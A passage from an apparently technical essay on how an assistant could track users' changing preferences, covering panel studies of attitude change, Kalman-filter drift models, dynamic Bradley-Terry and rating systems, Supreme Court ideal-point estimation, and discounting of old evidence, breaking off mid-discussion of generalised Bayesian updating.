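The assistant's estimate and the user's preferences can each change without the other changing. Philosophers have built separate models of how preferences change within a person. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2013) compares one by Sven Ove Hansson with one by Richard Bradley. Both models start from a few changed preferences and determine what else must change to keep the person's preferences consistent.

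Hansson's model has four kinds of change. In a revision, the person acquires a preference for one option over another. In a contraction, they lose such a preference, without necessarily coming to prefer the opposite. The other two, addition and subtraction, put an option under consideration or remove it. Hansson's term "revision" is confusing because it refers to a real change in the person, which an observer would have to respond to with what Katsuno and Mendelzon call an update.

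Suppose a user prefers short answers to medium ones and medium ones to long ones, and then comes to prefer long to short. Keeping both old preferences alongside the new one would create a cycle, so medium answers must now beat short ones, or long answers must now beat medium ones, or both. Under a principle of *conservatism*, the user should change no more than necessary, so only one of the two old preferences should reverse, but the principle doesn't determine which. An assistant that learns about the new preference for long answers should therefore become less certain about where medium answers rank, even though it hasn't seen the user choose or reject one since the change.

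Bradley's model is Bayesian and uses degrees of belief and desire, while Hansson's uses rankings. Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's model is unrealistic and leaves out an important mechanism of change. It also ignores information the person already has about which options are similar and where their ranking has gaps. That information matters to an observer too. If the user sees medium answers as similar to short ones, their new liking for long answers probably means they also prefer long answers to medium ones.

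### When the people change instead

When an assistant pools choices from many users, the overall share of each choice can change even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose type A users pick short answers 90% of the time and type B users pick them 10% of the time. With 70% type A and 30% type B, the overall share of short answers is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. If the mix becomes 40% type A and 60% type B, the share falls to 42%. A model that treated the population as a single person would infer that this person had become much less interested in short answers.

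The same fall could have happened in other ways. Thirty of every hundred users might have changed from type A to type B. Or there might be no types, and every user might have gone from picking short answers 66% of the time to 42%. The table shows what an analyst would see on average with one choice per user in each period.

| What happened | Everyone's short answers | Short answers of users present in both periods | Short both times, among those users |
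|---|---|---|---|
| 30 type A users leave and 30 type B users join | 66%, then 42% | 56%, then 56% | 47% |
| 30 type A users become type B | 66%, then 42% | 66%, then 42% | 35% |
| Every user's rate falls from 66% to 42% | 66%, then 42% | 66%, then 42% | 28% |

The pooled totals are identical in all three cases. Following the same users shows whether anyone changed, because in the first case the users who stayed are just as fond of short answers as before. Matching each user's two choices also distinguishes a large change in some people from a smaller change in everyone. Several choices per user would help distinguish these even if each period sampled different people, because they would show whether users fall into two groups, though not whether anyone had moved between them.

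The mix of choices can change without anyone joining or leaving. If type B users start asking more questions, their choices make up more of the total. Counting users instead of choices removes this effect.

US attitudes to gay marriage and legal marijuana, for example, both shifted considerably over recent decades. Kiley and Vaisey concluded from the General Social Survey panels that many individuals had changed their minds about gay marriage, while opinion on marijuana had moved mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. The contrast may be less sharp, because when they reanalysed the data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they found signs of lasting individual change on marijuana in at least one of the three panels.

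Following the same people has a weakness too, because some drop out. Vaisey and Kiley note that a panel will underestimate change if whatever makes people change their views also makes them stop answering. An assistant has the same problem if users whose tastes have changed are the most likely to stop using it.

### How often preferences change

A model that allows preferences to change needs some idea of how often they do. One recent source is a 13-week survey in *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which also presents a test of whether AI assistants notice changed preferences. The survey followed 160 people through seven rounds about two weeks apart. In each round, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale. In the next round, they said whether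 the experience had happened and rated the same six preferences again.

Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this definition, with a 95% interval from 13.2% to 21.9%. The share depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 69.6% at one point to 45.7% at two and 6.6% at four.

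The paper gives no comparison rate for two-week periods without an event, so the 17.5% can't be read as the effect of life events. People's ratings can change even when nothing has happened. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for no particular reason, about 17.5% of events would meet the definition. Those events would average about 2.2 large moves each, but Li and colleagues found 2.61, so the ratings tended to move together. An event could cause that, but so could a bad mood on the day of the survey or a few careless participants. Participants also reported events that they had delayed or cancelled, which Li and colleagues left out of their estimate. These reports are in the released data and might help to settle whether events were the cause.

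The estimate also compares only two ratings of each preference, so it doesn't separate lasting changes from passing ones. The sample was narrow, with about 87% of participants working in data annotation or AI training and nearly all under 40. Participants also chose the preferences they expected the event to affect, which probably makes the rate higher than it would be for random preferences.

Telling lasting change from passing change takes at least three measurements, and Kiley and Vaisey built their study around this. They compared two accounts of how people answer the same question over time. On the *settled dispositions* account, each person has a fixed baseline, and events push their answers away from it only temporarily. Both earlier answers are then equally good guides to the third. On the *active updating* account, a change carries forward into later answers, so the second answer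 is a better guide than the first. For person $i$, with answers $y_{i1}$, $y_{i2}$ and $y_{i3}$, they fitted

$$\mathbb{E}(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_{i1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant and $\beta$ measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one overall. The parameter $\phi$ is the share of the predictive weight on the second answer. It is 0.5 if everyone has a settled disposition and moves towards 1 as lasting changes become more important.

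Across 183 attitudes and behaviours, most values of $\phi$ were between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the items showed no evidence of lasting change. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview. Kiley and Vaisey found that 147 did, and they treat the 18 additional people, under 1% of the sample, as the evidence for lasting change.

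That subtraction probably undercounts lasting changes. People who changed lastingly should keep the new answer every time, and only the others should keep it half the time. With 37 lasting changers and 220 others, we would expect 37 + 110 = 147 people to keep the new answer, which matches the data. By this estimate, 1.6% of the sample changed lastingly within two years, and about 11% changed their answer at all. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, less than 1% of people changed lastingly on most items, and no more than 5% did on any item. The same correction would roughly double those figures.

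Other features of the method make lasting change harder to find. Random errors in people's answers pull $\phi$ towards 0.5. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the shift changes $\alpha$ but not $\phi$. Where there was lasting change, it was related to age for only 22 of 108 items, and in most of those it was more common among younger people.

The 2021 reanalysis fitted a different statistical model to all three answers instead of only predicting the last. It treated each question in each panel as a separate case, 536 in all. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. But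 Vaisey and Kiley say that neither of their methods can measure what proportion of people changed, so the percentages given above for individual questions are rough.

Later work disputes how strongly these findings support stability. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, while a growing number of studies using long-running panels find changes after major life transitions. He used six long-running panels to fit a model that allows for both early imprinting and later change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys in five countries, it found that change within individuals was common but generally small. This is compatible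 with Kiley and Vaisey's results if many people change a little and few change a lot. It also makes slow drift a more plausible default for attitudes than frequent large jumps.

None of these panels measured anything as minor as a taste for short answers, and the available rates are very far apart. The 13-week survey would imply four or five changes per person per year if events like those it covered happened every two weeks and every change it counted were real and lasting. The abortion question, with 37 lasting changes among 2,259 people in two years, implies about one change per person every 120 years. A 1% chance of a jump before each choice falls between the two, at one jump a year for a user who makes a hundred choices a year. Everyday tastes probably change more often than moral convictions, but much of the gap exists because the survey figure includes passing changes and the abortion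 figure excludes them. Someone designing an assistant would do better to estimate the rate from the assistant's own returning users, with at least three observations of each, than to borrow either figure.

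## Tracking gradual drift

If a user's taste moves a little between one choice and the next, the model needs a preference that can move too. The simplest way is to add a small random step between observations. With $\theta_t$ as the preference at observation $t$,

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \delta_t, \qquad \delta_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, q).$$

This is a random walk with drift variance $q$. Over $n$ steps the preference typically moves by about $\sqrt{nq}$, so with $q = 0.01$ it typically moves by about 0.1 in one step and about 1 in 100 steps.

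We observe $\theta_t$ only through the noisy choices it produces. A model of a changing quantity that is observed only indirectly is called a *state-space model*. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) uses this framework to describe the systems that rate chess players and online gamers, which face the same problem because skill also changes.

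### Widen, then update

Updating takes two stages. The first works out where the preference might have moved since the last observation:

$$p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1}) = \int p(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1})\, p(\theta_{t-1} \mid D_{t-1})\, d\theta_{t-1}.$$

Here $D_{t-1}$ stands for all observations before time $t$. For a random walk, this stage widens the posterior without moving its centre. The second stage applies Bayes' rule to the new observation, with the widened posterior as the prior. Yu and Cohen's dynamic model has the same two stages, but its first stage mixes in some of the original prior instead of spreading the posterior outwards.

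When everything is normally distributed, the calculation reduces to a few lines of arithmetic known as the Kalman filter. Suppose that after each answer the user reports, on a numerical scale, how much they preferred the short version. Each report $y_t$ equals $\theta_t$ plus noise of variance $r$. If the current estimate is $m$ with variance $P$, the filter computes

$$P^- = P + q, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + r}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + K(y_t - m), \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P^-.$$

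$P^-$ is the widened variance, and $K$ is the weight on the new report.

With $r = 1$, $q = 0.01$ and a starting variance of 1, the variance falls quickly at first, then levels off at about 0.095. From then on, drift raises it to about 0.105 before each report, and the report brings it back to 0.095. Because $r$ is 1, $K$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ are equal, so the table gives both.

| Reports so far | Variance and weight, fixed preference ($q = 0$) | Variance and weight, drifting preference ($q = 0.01$) |
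|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.120 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

If the estimate is 1 after a hundred reports and the next report is 0, the drifting model lowers its estimate to 0.905 and the fixed model to 0.990. In the drifting model, each report loses about 9.5% of its weight whenever a new one arrives, so the latest seven reports carry half the total weight, compared with 7% in the fixed model. Multiplying the weight of old evidence by a discount factor below 1 at every step produces the same fading without a model of drift.

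The filter still lags behind a steady trend, because it assumes the preference follows a random walk, which is as likely to go down as up. If the preference rises by the same amount before every report, the estimate settles about 9.5 reports behind it. A modeller who expects trends can add the slope as a second hidden quantity and estimate both.

### Drifting utilities

Most assistants see choices, not numerical reports. The *dynamic Bradley-Terry model* handles these by letting the utilities in the ordinary rule depend on time:

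$$P(i \text{ over } j \text{ at time } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i(t)-u_j(t))}}.$$

*A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) credits Fahrmeir and Tutz with first applying it in 1994, when they used a state-space model to analyze sports results. The random walk is only one way to model how the utilities change. *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) builds a more general model that includes the random walk as a special case.

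For choices, the Kalman equations work only as an approximation, because a choice isn't a normally distributed number. When the user picks the short answer with probability $p$, one choice carries about as much information about the utility gap as a report with noise variance $1/(p(1-p))$. At $p = 0.8$ that variance is 6.25, so a choice is far less informative than the reports in the example above. With a drift variance of 0.01 per choice, the variance of the gap settles near 0.245. The assistant's 95% interval for the rate of short answers is then roughly 0.60 to 0.91, and more choices don't narrow it. The fixed model's interval was 0.71 to 0.87 after 100 choices and would have kept narrowing.

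### How rating systems handle time

A rating system treats a match as a choice between two players, with skill in place of utility. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) points out that if the system treated skill as fixed, its ratings would eventually stop changing. Glicko, first used for chess, therefore increases the variance of each player's skill in proportion to the time since their last update. The programming-contest sites Codeforces and TopCoder increase it by a constant amount, and only when the player competes.

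The difference matters when a user takes a break. Suppose the assistant's user normally makes 100 choices a year, so a drift variance of 0.01 per choice equals 1 per year. After a six-month break, widening by elapsed time would expand the interval from 0.60–0.91 to about 0.42–0.96, while widening per choice would leave it almost unchanged. Elapsed time is probably the better measure for a taste that changes with the user's job or reading, and the number of choices is probably better for one that changes through using the assistant.

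TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed for online games, shows why the widening is necessary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its update for the mean skill $\mu_i$ of a player who beats player $j$:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{c}\, v\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c = \sqrt{2\beta^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the skill estimate, $\beta^2$ is the variance of a player's performance from game to game, and $v$ is larger for more surprising wins. For two players with equal means and $\beta^2 = 0.5$, the winner's mean rises by 0.46 if both estimates have a variance of 1, but by only 0.07 if both have a variance of 0.1. Without widening, the variances would keep shrinking and the ratings would nearly stop changing.

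These systems estimate today's skill from past results, which is called *filtering*. *Smoothing* also uses later results to improve the estimates for earlier dates. TrueSkill Through Time adds smoothing to TrueSkill, so beating a newcomer counts for more once the newcomer's later games show that they were already strong. In the Kalman example, smoothing cuts the variance for a date in the middle of a long record from 0.095 to about 0.050. It can't improve today's estimate, because there are no later observations. *Rapid Probabilistic Interest Learning from Domain-Specific Pairwise Image Comparisons* (2017) applies smoothing to people's interest in images. It treats interest as a random walk along the frames of a video, so comparisons involving one frame also inform the estimates for neighbouring frames.

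### Supreme Court justices

Political scientists have used a drifting preference model to study whether US Supreme Court justices change their views. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, analysed 3,450 non-unanimous cases from the 1953 to 1999 terms, in which 29 justices voted. Each justice $j$ has an *ideal point* $\theta_{t,j}$ in term $t$, a position on a line from liberal to conservative. The probability that the justice votes to reverse the lower court in case $k$ is

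$$\Phi(\alpha_k + \beta_k\,\theta_{t,j}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\alpha_k$ measures how far the case favours reversal in general, and $\beta_k$ measures how strongly it divides liberals from conservatives, and in which direction. Estimating $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ for every case helps to separate a change in the justice from a change in the cases the Court hears. Between terms, each ideal point takes a random step. The estimation runs a Kalman filter forwards through a justice's career and then samples positions backwards, so later votes also inform the earlier positions.

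Many justices moved left or right during their time on the court. Harry Blackmun, whom Nixon appointed, started well to the right of centre and retired well to the left. Martin and Quinn estimated a probability of 0.00 that he was further right in 1980 than in his first term. For Potter Stewart, the probability that he was further right in 1979 than in 1958 was 0.14, which they didn't count as a significant change. John Harlan moved right and then back. He was almost certainly further right in 1964 than in 1954, but the probability that he was further right in 1970 than in 1954 was only 0.55.

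Allowing ideal points to move barely improved the model's fit. The model classified 76% of votes correctly, compared with 74% for a model with constant ideal points and 63% for always guessing reversal. Despite fitting almost as well, the constant model can be very wrong about a particular person. For example, it gives Blackmun a single position near the centre for his whole career.

Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, extended the analysis to cover the 1937–2005 terms and found that virtually every justice since the 1930s had moved, some changing direction several times. They argue that if Sandra Day O'Connor had kept her initial preferences, she would probably not have cast the fifth vote to uphold the University of Michigan law school's affirmative action programme in 2003. *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences About Supreme Court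 Justices* uses the same model to warn against judging justices by their first year, because most move significantly away from where they started.

The estimated paths also depend on the voting model. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) calls Martin and Quinn's method the de facto gold standard and compares it with a dynamic model that relates positions to votes differently. Martin and Quinn's model places Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson near the centre in 1949 and 1950, while the alternative ranks them as the Court's two most conservative members. *Dynamic Factor Models for Binary Data in Circular Spaces* (2023), which places justices on a circle instead of a line, also finds different paths for Frankfurter, Hugo Black and William Douglas. An error in the voting model can therefore be mistaken for drift or hide real drift.

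### When the group moves too

Martin and Quinn gave each justice a separate random walk. In a large population, people's preferences may also shift together, as when a fashion for short answers spreads. A population model can represent this by splitting person $i$'s preference into a group average $\mu_t$ and a personal deviation $d_{i,t}$:

$$\theta_{i,t} = \mu_t + d_{i,t}, \qquad \mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad d_{i,t} = \varphi\, d_{i,t-1} + \delta_{i,t}.$$

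The steps $\eta_t$ and $\delta_{i,t}$ have separate variances $q_\mu$ and $q_d$, so the group and the individuals can drift at different rates. The general model that Martin and Quinn describe allows this, since it tracks a list of hidden quantities and gives each its own drift variance. Setting $\varphi$ slightly below 1 pulls people gently back towards the average. Without that pull, people's tastes in the model would grow further apart forever. With $\varphi = 0.99$ and $q_d = 0.02$, the variance between people settles near 1.

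When a report differs from its forecast, the model adjusts its estimates of the group average and the person's deviation from it according to the uncertainty in each. Suppose that, after widening, the variance is 0.01 for the group average and 0.09 for each person's deviation, and that a report has noise variance 1. If one user's report is 0.5 above the forecast, that user's deviation rises by 0.041 and the group average by 0.005. If reports from a hundred users average 0.5 above their forecasts, the group average rises by 0.24, which also raises the estimates for users who have made no recent choices. Standard rating systems don't make this adjustment because, as Duffield and colleagues note, they assume that each player's skill evolves independently of everyone else's.

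Different parts of one person's preference can also drift at different rates. Zafari, Moser and Baarslag (2018), in *Modelling and Analysis of Temporal Preference Drifts*, separate how generously a user rates films in general, how much they care about features such as genre or language, and which genres they like. The pattern of change in these components varied considerably between datasets, so a drift rate learned from films may not suit music. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that assistants should track momentary context, session goals and long-term traits at once. A state-space model can do this by adding a component that fades within hours to one that drifts over months, though a few choices will rarely show which of the two has changed.

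### Learning to track from simulated shifts

A neural network can also learn from experience to track changing preferences, without an explicit drift variance. *Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such method, Dynamic Preference Inference. The preferences are an artificial agent's own weights on objectives such as speed, safety and saving energy, and no human user is involved. A network takes the last three states of the environment as input and outputs a normal distribution over the weights. The agent draws eight sets of weights from this distribution, picks the set under which it expects the highest weighted reward, and acts on that set.

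Unlike a Kalman filter, the method starts each step from the same broad prior, so the agent's only memory is the three-state window. It also favours weights that make the agent's prospects look good, which is reasonable when an agent sets its own priorities but would be a poor way to find out what a person wants.

Cao and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks in which sudden events change what matters. In the first, an agent queuing for food can wait or cut in as its energy drops or the line slows down. In the second, it crosses a maze where the deadline may shorten by 30%, new hazards may appear, or the energy needed to move may double. In the third, a running robot faces similar shocks. The table gives success rates. The event rules baseline gets preference weights from hand-written rules for each event, and the oracle sees the events and adjusts its weights at every step.

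| Method | Queue | Maze | Running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 10% | 1% | – |
| Event rules | 25% | 0% | 53% |
| Dynamic Preference Inference | 40% | 59% | 81% |
| Trained only to succeed | 47% | 61% | – |
| Oracle | 49% | 63% | 100% |

Inferring the weights worked much better than fixing them. But an agent trained only on whether it succeeded, with no preference weights, succeeded slightly more often, even though the paper's main text reports a higher success rate for Dynamic Preference Inference. That agent earned much lower total rewards, so inferring the weights did help with balancing several objectives at once. The network learned from about 150,000 steps in environments with the same kinds of events as the test. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that all their environments are simulated. A version for real users would need training data in which people's preferences change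 as future users' will, which is a form of the drift rate problem.

### Choosing the drift rate

Every method so far needs an assumption about how fast preferences move. Duffield and colleagues warn that the filter's estimates can be badly wrong without accurate values for such parameters. In the Kalman example, suppose the true drift variance is 0.01 but the filter assumes a different value. After many reports, it performs as follows.

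| Assumed drift variance | Typical error | Error the filter expects | How often its 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 0.01 (correct) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 98% |

If the assumed drift rate is too low, the filter averages over outdated reports, and if the rate is too high, the filter overreacts to noise. In this example, a guess ten times too low reduces accuracy as much as one ten times too high, but only the low guess produces an overconfident estimate. Someone who has to guess the rate should therefore usually guess high.

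Martin and Quinn set the drift variance by hand, using 0.1 per term for every justice except Douglas, and then tried other values. At 0.01, several justices still moved significantly, but near 0.001 the paths became fairly flat. Over 20 terms, a justice can typically drift by about 1.4 with a variance of 0.1, but by only 0.14 with a variance of 0.001. They gave Douglas 0.001 to keep his estimates under control, because he was so extreme and heard so few cases late in his career. That choice largely amounts to assuming that his position didn't change. *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots* (2024) likewise attributes the smoothness of Martin and Quinn's positions over time to the method's design.

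The alternative is to learn the rate from the data. For any candidate $q$, the filter gives a probability to each observation before it arrives, and multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole record:

$$P(y_{1:n} \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, q).$$

The analyst can pick the $q$ that makes this largest, or put a prior on $q$ and average over the posterior. Either way, the record may not determine $q$ well, because a wrong $q$ hardly affects the forecasts. Assuming $q = 0.001$ when it is actually 0.01 raises the mean squared error of the next forecast by only about 7%, but the filter's 95% intervals then contain the true value only 60% of the time.

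Sparse choices make this worse, since each one carries little information. Suppose a user picks the short answer about 80% of the time, and their utility gap has a true drift variance of 0.01 per choice. By a standard large-sample approximation, 100 choices would be enough to estimate the drift variance only to within a factor of about 16 in either direction. Narrowing that to a factor of two would take about 1,600 choices, or sixteen years at 100 choices a year.

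Methods that don't use a random walk face the same problem. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) estimates changing utilities with far fewer assumptions about how they move. But an analyst who estimates the utilities at a given date by giving more weight to choices made closer to that date still has to decide how quickly the weight should fall with distance in time, and that decision serves the same purpose as choosing $q$.

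Pooling users helps more, because if sixteen users drift at the same rate, the analyst can estimate that rate roughly as well from a hundred choices by each as from 1,600 by one. A shared rate will be too low for users whose tastes change unusually fast, though, and the assistant will be overconfident about them. A hierarchical model can give each user their own rate, drawn from a population distribution, but a user with few choices will still get an estimate close to the average.

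## Discounting old evidence

A cheaper way to follow a changing preference is to keep the fixed-preference model and make old choices count for less. Before multiplying the probabilities of the observed choices together, the model raises each one to a power, which is 1 for the newest choice and shrinks as the choice ages. With a discount factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the posterior after $n$ choices is

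$$p(\theta \mid D_n) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid \theta)^{\lambda^{\,n-i}},$$

where $\pi$ is the prior and $c_i$ is the $i$-th choice. A power below 1 weakens what a choice says about the user. Suppose a short answer is four times as probable from one type of user as from another. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the power falls to 0.49 after fourteen more choices, and the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.

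### The running example with a discount factor of 0.95

To update, the short-answer assistant still only needs two tallies, one of short choices and one of long choices. Before each new choice, it multiplies both tallies by 0.95, and after the choice it adds one to the tally that matches. The tallies can never total more than $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. If a user takes the short answer 80% of the time, the tallies settle around 16 and 4. With a flat prior, the posterior is then about Beta(17,5), with a mean of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.92.

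Now the user switches from 80% to 20%. After $m$ more choices, the old ones make up $0.95^m$ of the total weight. The estimate falls below 0.5 when that share drops below one half, which takes 14 choices instead of 100. The interval includes the new rate of 0.2 after about 25 choices, compared with more than 5,000 under the fixed-preference model. The delay no longer depends on the length of the history, so the estimate also takes 14 choices to fall below 0.5 for a user with a thousand choices at the old rate.

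With discounting, a model with a list of user types recovers just as quickly. If one type picks the short answer 80% of the time and another 20%, the discounted surplus of short choices levels off at about 12, which keeps the odds around 17 million to 1. Without discounting, the odds would reach $10^{36}$ to 1 after a hundred choices. When the user's preference changes, 14 choices at the new rate bring the discounted odds back to even.

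This discount factor also limits the posterior to about 20 observations' worth of evidence. Its standard deviation therefore stays near 0.09 even if the user's preferences never change, while the fixed model's falls to 0.04 after a hundred choices and 0.013 after a thousand. The table shows the same trade-off for other discount factors, for a user with a long history.

| Discount factor | Most evidence it can hold | Choices until the estimate passes 0.5 | Standard deviation if nothing changes |
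|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 choices | 7 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 20 choices | 14 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 50 choices | 35 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 100 choices | 69 | 0.04 |

If the preference is constant, the discounted posterior is less certain than it should be. With a discount factor of 0.95, the posterior is as wide as if it were based on 20 fully weighted choices, but the estimate averages over many lightly weighted choices and is as precise as a plain average of 39. It therefore typically varies by about 0.06, not the 0.09 that the posterior implies. The extra width is useful only if the preference might be changing.

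Discounting also makes the prior's influence permanent, because the evidence never exceeds the equivalent of 20 choices while the prior keeps its full weight. The earlier prior, based on users who mostly liked short answers, was Beta(8,2). If a new user takes the short answer 20% of the time, the posterior settles around Beta(12,18), and the estimate stays near 0.40 however many choices the user makes. An assistant that discounts should therefore start from a weak prior or discount the prior along with the choices.

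### When discounting matches a drift model

For the Kalman filter, discounting means dividing the variance by $\lambda$ before each report instead of adding a drift variance $q$. Once the filter has settled down, the two are the same calculation if

$$q = \frac{r(1-\lambda)^2}{\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the noise variance of a report. The earlier example, with $r = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.905.

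The formula also gives the rate of preference change that a discount factor implies. Suppose a user chooses short answers 80% of the time, and each choice is as informative as a report of the utility gap with a noise variance of 6.25. A factor of 0.95 then implies a drift variance of about 0.016 per choice. Over a hundred choices, the utility gap would typically move by about 1.3, which is almost enough to make this user indifferent to length. If such fast change seems implausible, a factor closer to 1 is more suitable.

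Discounting matches the random walk only if choices arrive steadily and carry similar amounts of information. Suppose the assistant discounts by elapsed time and the user takes a six-month break, long enough for fifty choices at the usual pace. The matching random walk would raise the variance of the utility gap from 0.31 to about 1.1. Discounting raises it to about 4.1, because dividing by 0.95 fifty times multiplies the variance by 13. The posterior is then nearly as vague as the prior for a new user.

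A similar problem arises with an attribute that the user's choices rarely reveal. If the assistant discounts the prior too, a hundred updates without evidence multiply that attribute's variance by 169. Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, set out the main alternatives side by side. One adds a constant to the variance, as the random walk does. Another multiplies it. A third pulls both the mean $m$ and the variance $P$ back towards their starting values $m_0$ and $P_0$:

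$$m \leftarrow \lambda m + (1-\lambda)m_0, \qquad P \leftarrow \lambda^2 P + (1-\lambda^2)P_0.$$

With this rule, an assistant that receives no evidence returns to its prior and never becomes less certain than the prior. The rule suits a user whose tastes vary around a typical level. If a user's tastes have moved away from that level for good, the pull back to the prior causes error, as the permanent Beta(8,2) prior did.

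No single discount factor matches a model of sudden jumps. Unlike Yu and Cohen's dynamic model, the discounted posterior reserves no probability for a completely fresh preference. At Beta(17,5), the density at a rate of 0.2 is below 0.000001, and if the preference jumps to that rate, the estimate has to move there gradually.

### Windows, power priors and variance floors

A *sliding window* gives full weight to the latest $w$ choices and none to the rest. In the running example, the estimate passes 0.5 once new choices fill half the window. A window of 39 choices gives an estimate as steady as a discount factor of 0.95 does, but the estimate takes 20 new choices to pass 0.5, compared with 14 under discounting. After 39 new choices, though, the window contains no choices made under the old preference, while discounting still gives them about 13% of the weight. A sliding window also requires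 storing all $w$ choices, whereas discounting requires only two tallies.

Medical statisticians often face a different version of the problem, in which an old study and a new one may or may not agree. Their *power prior*, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, applies one exponent $a_0$ to the whole of the old dataset $D_0$:

$$p(\theta \mid D_0, a_0) \propto P(D_0 \mid \theta)^{a_0}\,\pi(\theta).$$

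*From priors to performance* (2026) explains that an exponent of 1 gives the ordinary sequential update and an exponent of 0 gives the initial prior. If the assistant applies an exponent of 0.2 to last year's 80 short and 20 long choices, it starts this year with Beta(17,5), the same posterior as before. The power prior gives all of last year's choices the same weight, which makes sense if the preference may have changed on a known date, such as the start of a new job.

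The exponent can be learned from the data, but *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) points out that the original method could give different answers depending on constants in the likelihood that carry no information about $\theta$. It studies a normalised version that avoids this problem. However, *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) cites a proof that, for generalised linear models, which include the logistic model of choice, the learned exponent collapses to 0 under any discrepancy between the old and new data but doesn't converge to 1 even if they agree perfectly. The title of an earlier paper, *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022), describes the same problem.

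Agreement between old and new records is only weak evidence against discounting, as the running example shows. Suppose last year's record and this year's each contain exactly 80 short choices out of 100. This year's record is then only about 1.2 times as probable under an exponent of 1 as under an exponent of 0.5, because both exponents lead to a forecast rate close to 0.8. For the same reason, an assistant can't expect to learn from one stable user that it should stop discounting.

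A *variance floor* changes the fixed-preference model only when a variance falls below a set minimum. *Topic-Level Bayesian Surprise and Serendipity for Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2023) uses one to follow readers' tastes in books. Its model gives each reader a weight for every topic and updates the weights by Bayesian linear regression after each rating. Before each update, it finds the independent directions in which the weights can vary and raises any variance below the minimum to the minimum. In the Kalman example, a floor of 0.1 would have no effect on the first nine reports. After that, each new report would get a weight of about 0.09, about the same as with a discount factor of 0.91. Unlike discounting, the floor adds no variance in directions where the variance is already above the minimum.

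Hasan and Bunescu built the model to find books that would pleasantly surprise a reader, and they tested it against hand-made labels for 449 books read by four people, so their results are weak evidence of how well a floor tracks changing tastes. They also tried giving older books less weight in a simpler method that averages a reader's history, but a plain average worked better. With only a few dozen or a few hundred ratings per person, the harm from losing evidence can easily outweigh the benefit of favoring recent ratings.

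### Whether discounting is properly Bayesian

Critics can fairly say that discounting isn't Bayes' rule. If a user chooses the short answer with probability 0.8 and the other answer with probability 0.2, raising these to the power 0.95 gives 0.809 and 0.217, which add up to more than 1 and so aren't probabilities of the user's choices. The discounted posterior therefore doesn't follow from an explicit model of how the user chooses, and it isn't obvious what its 95% interval means.

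Generalised Bayesian updating offers a reply. It replaces the likelihood with a loss function $\ell$ that measures how badly each value of $\theta$ accounts for a choice $c$:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(c,\,\theta)}.$$

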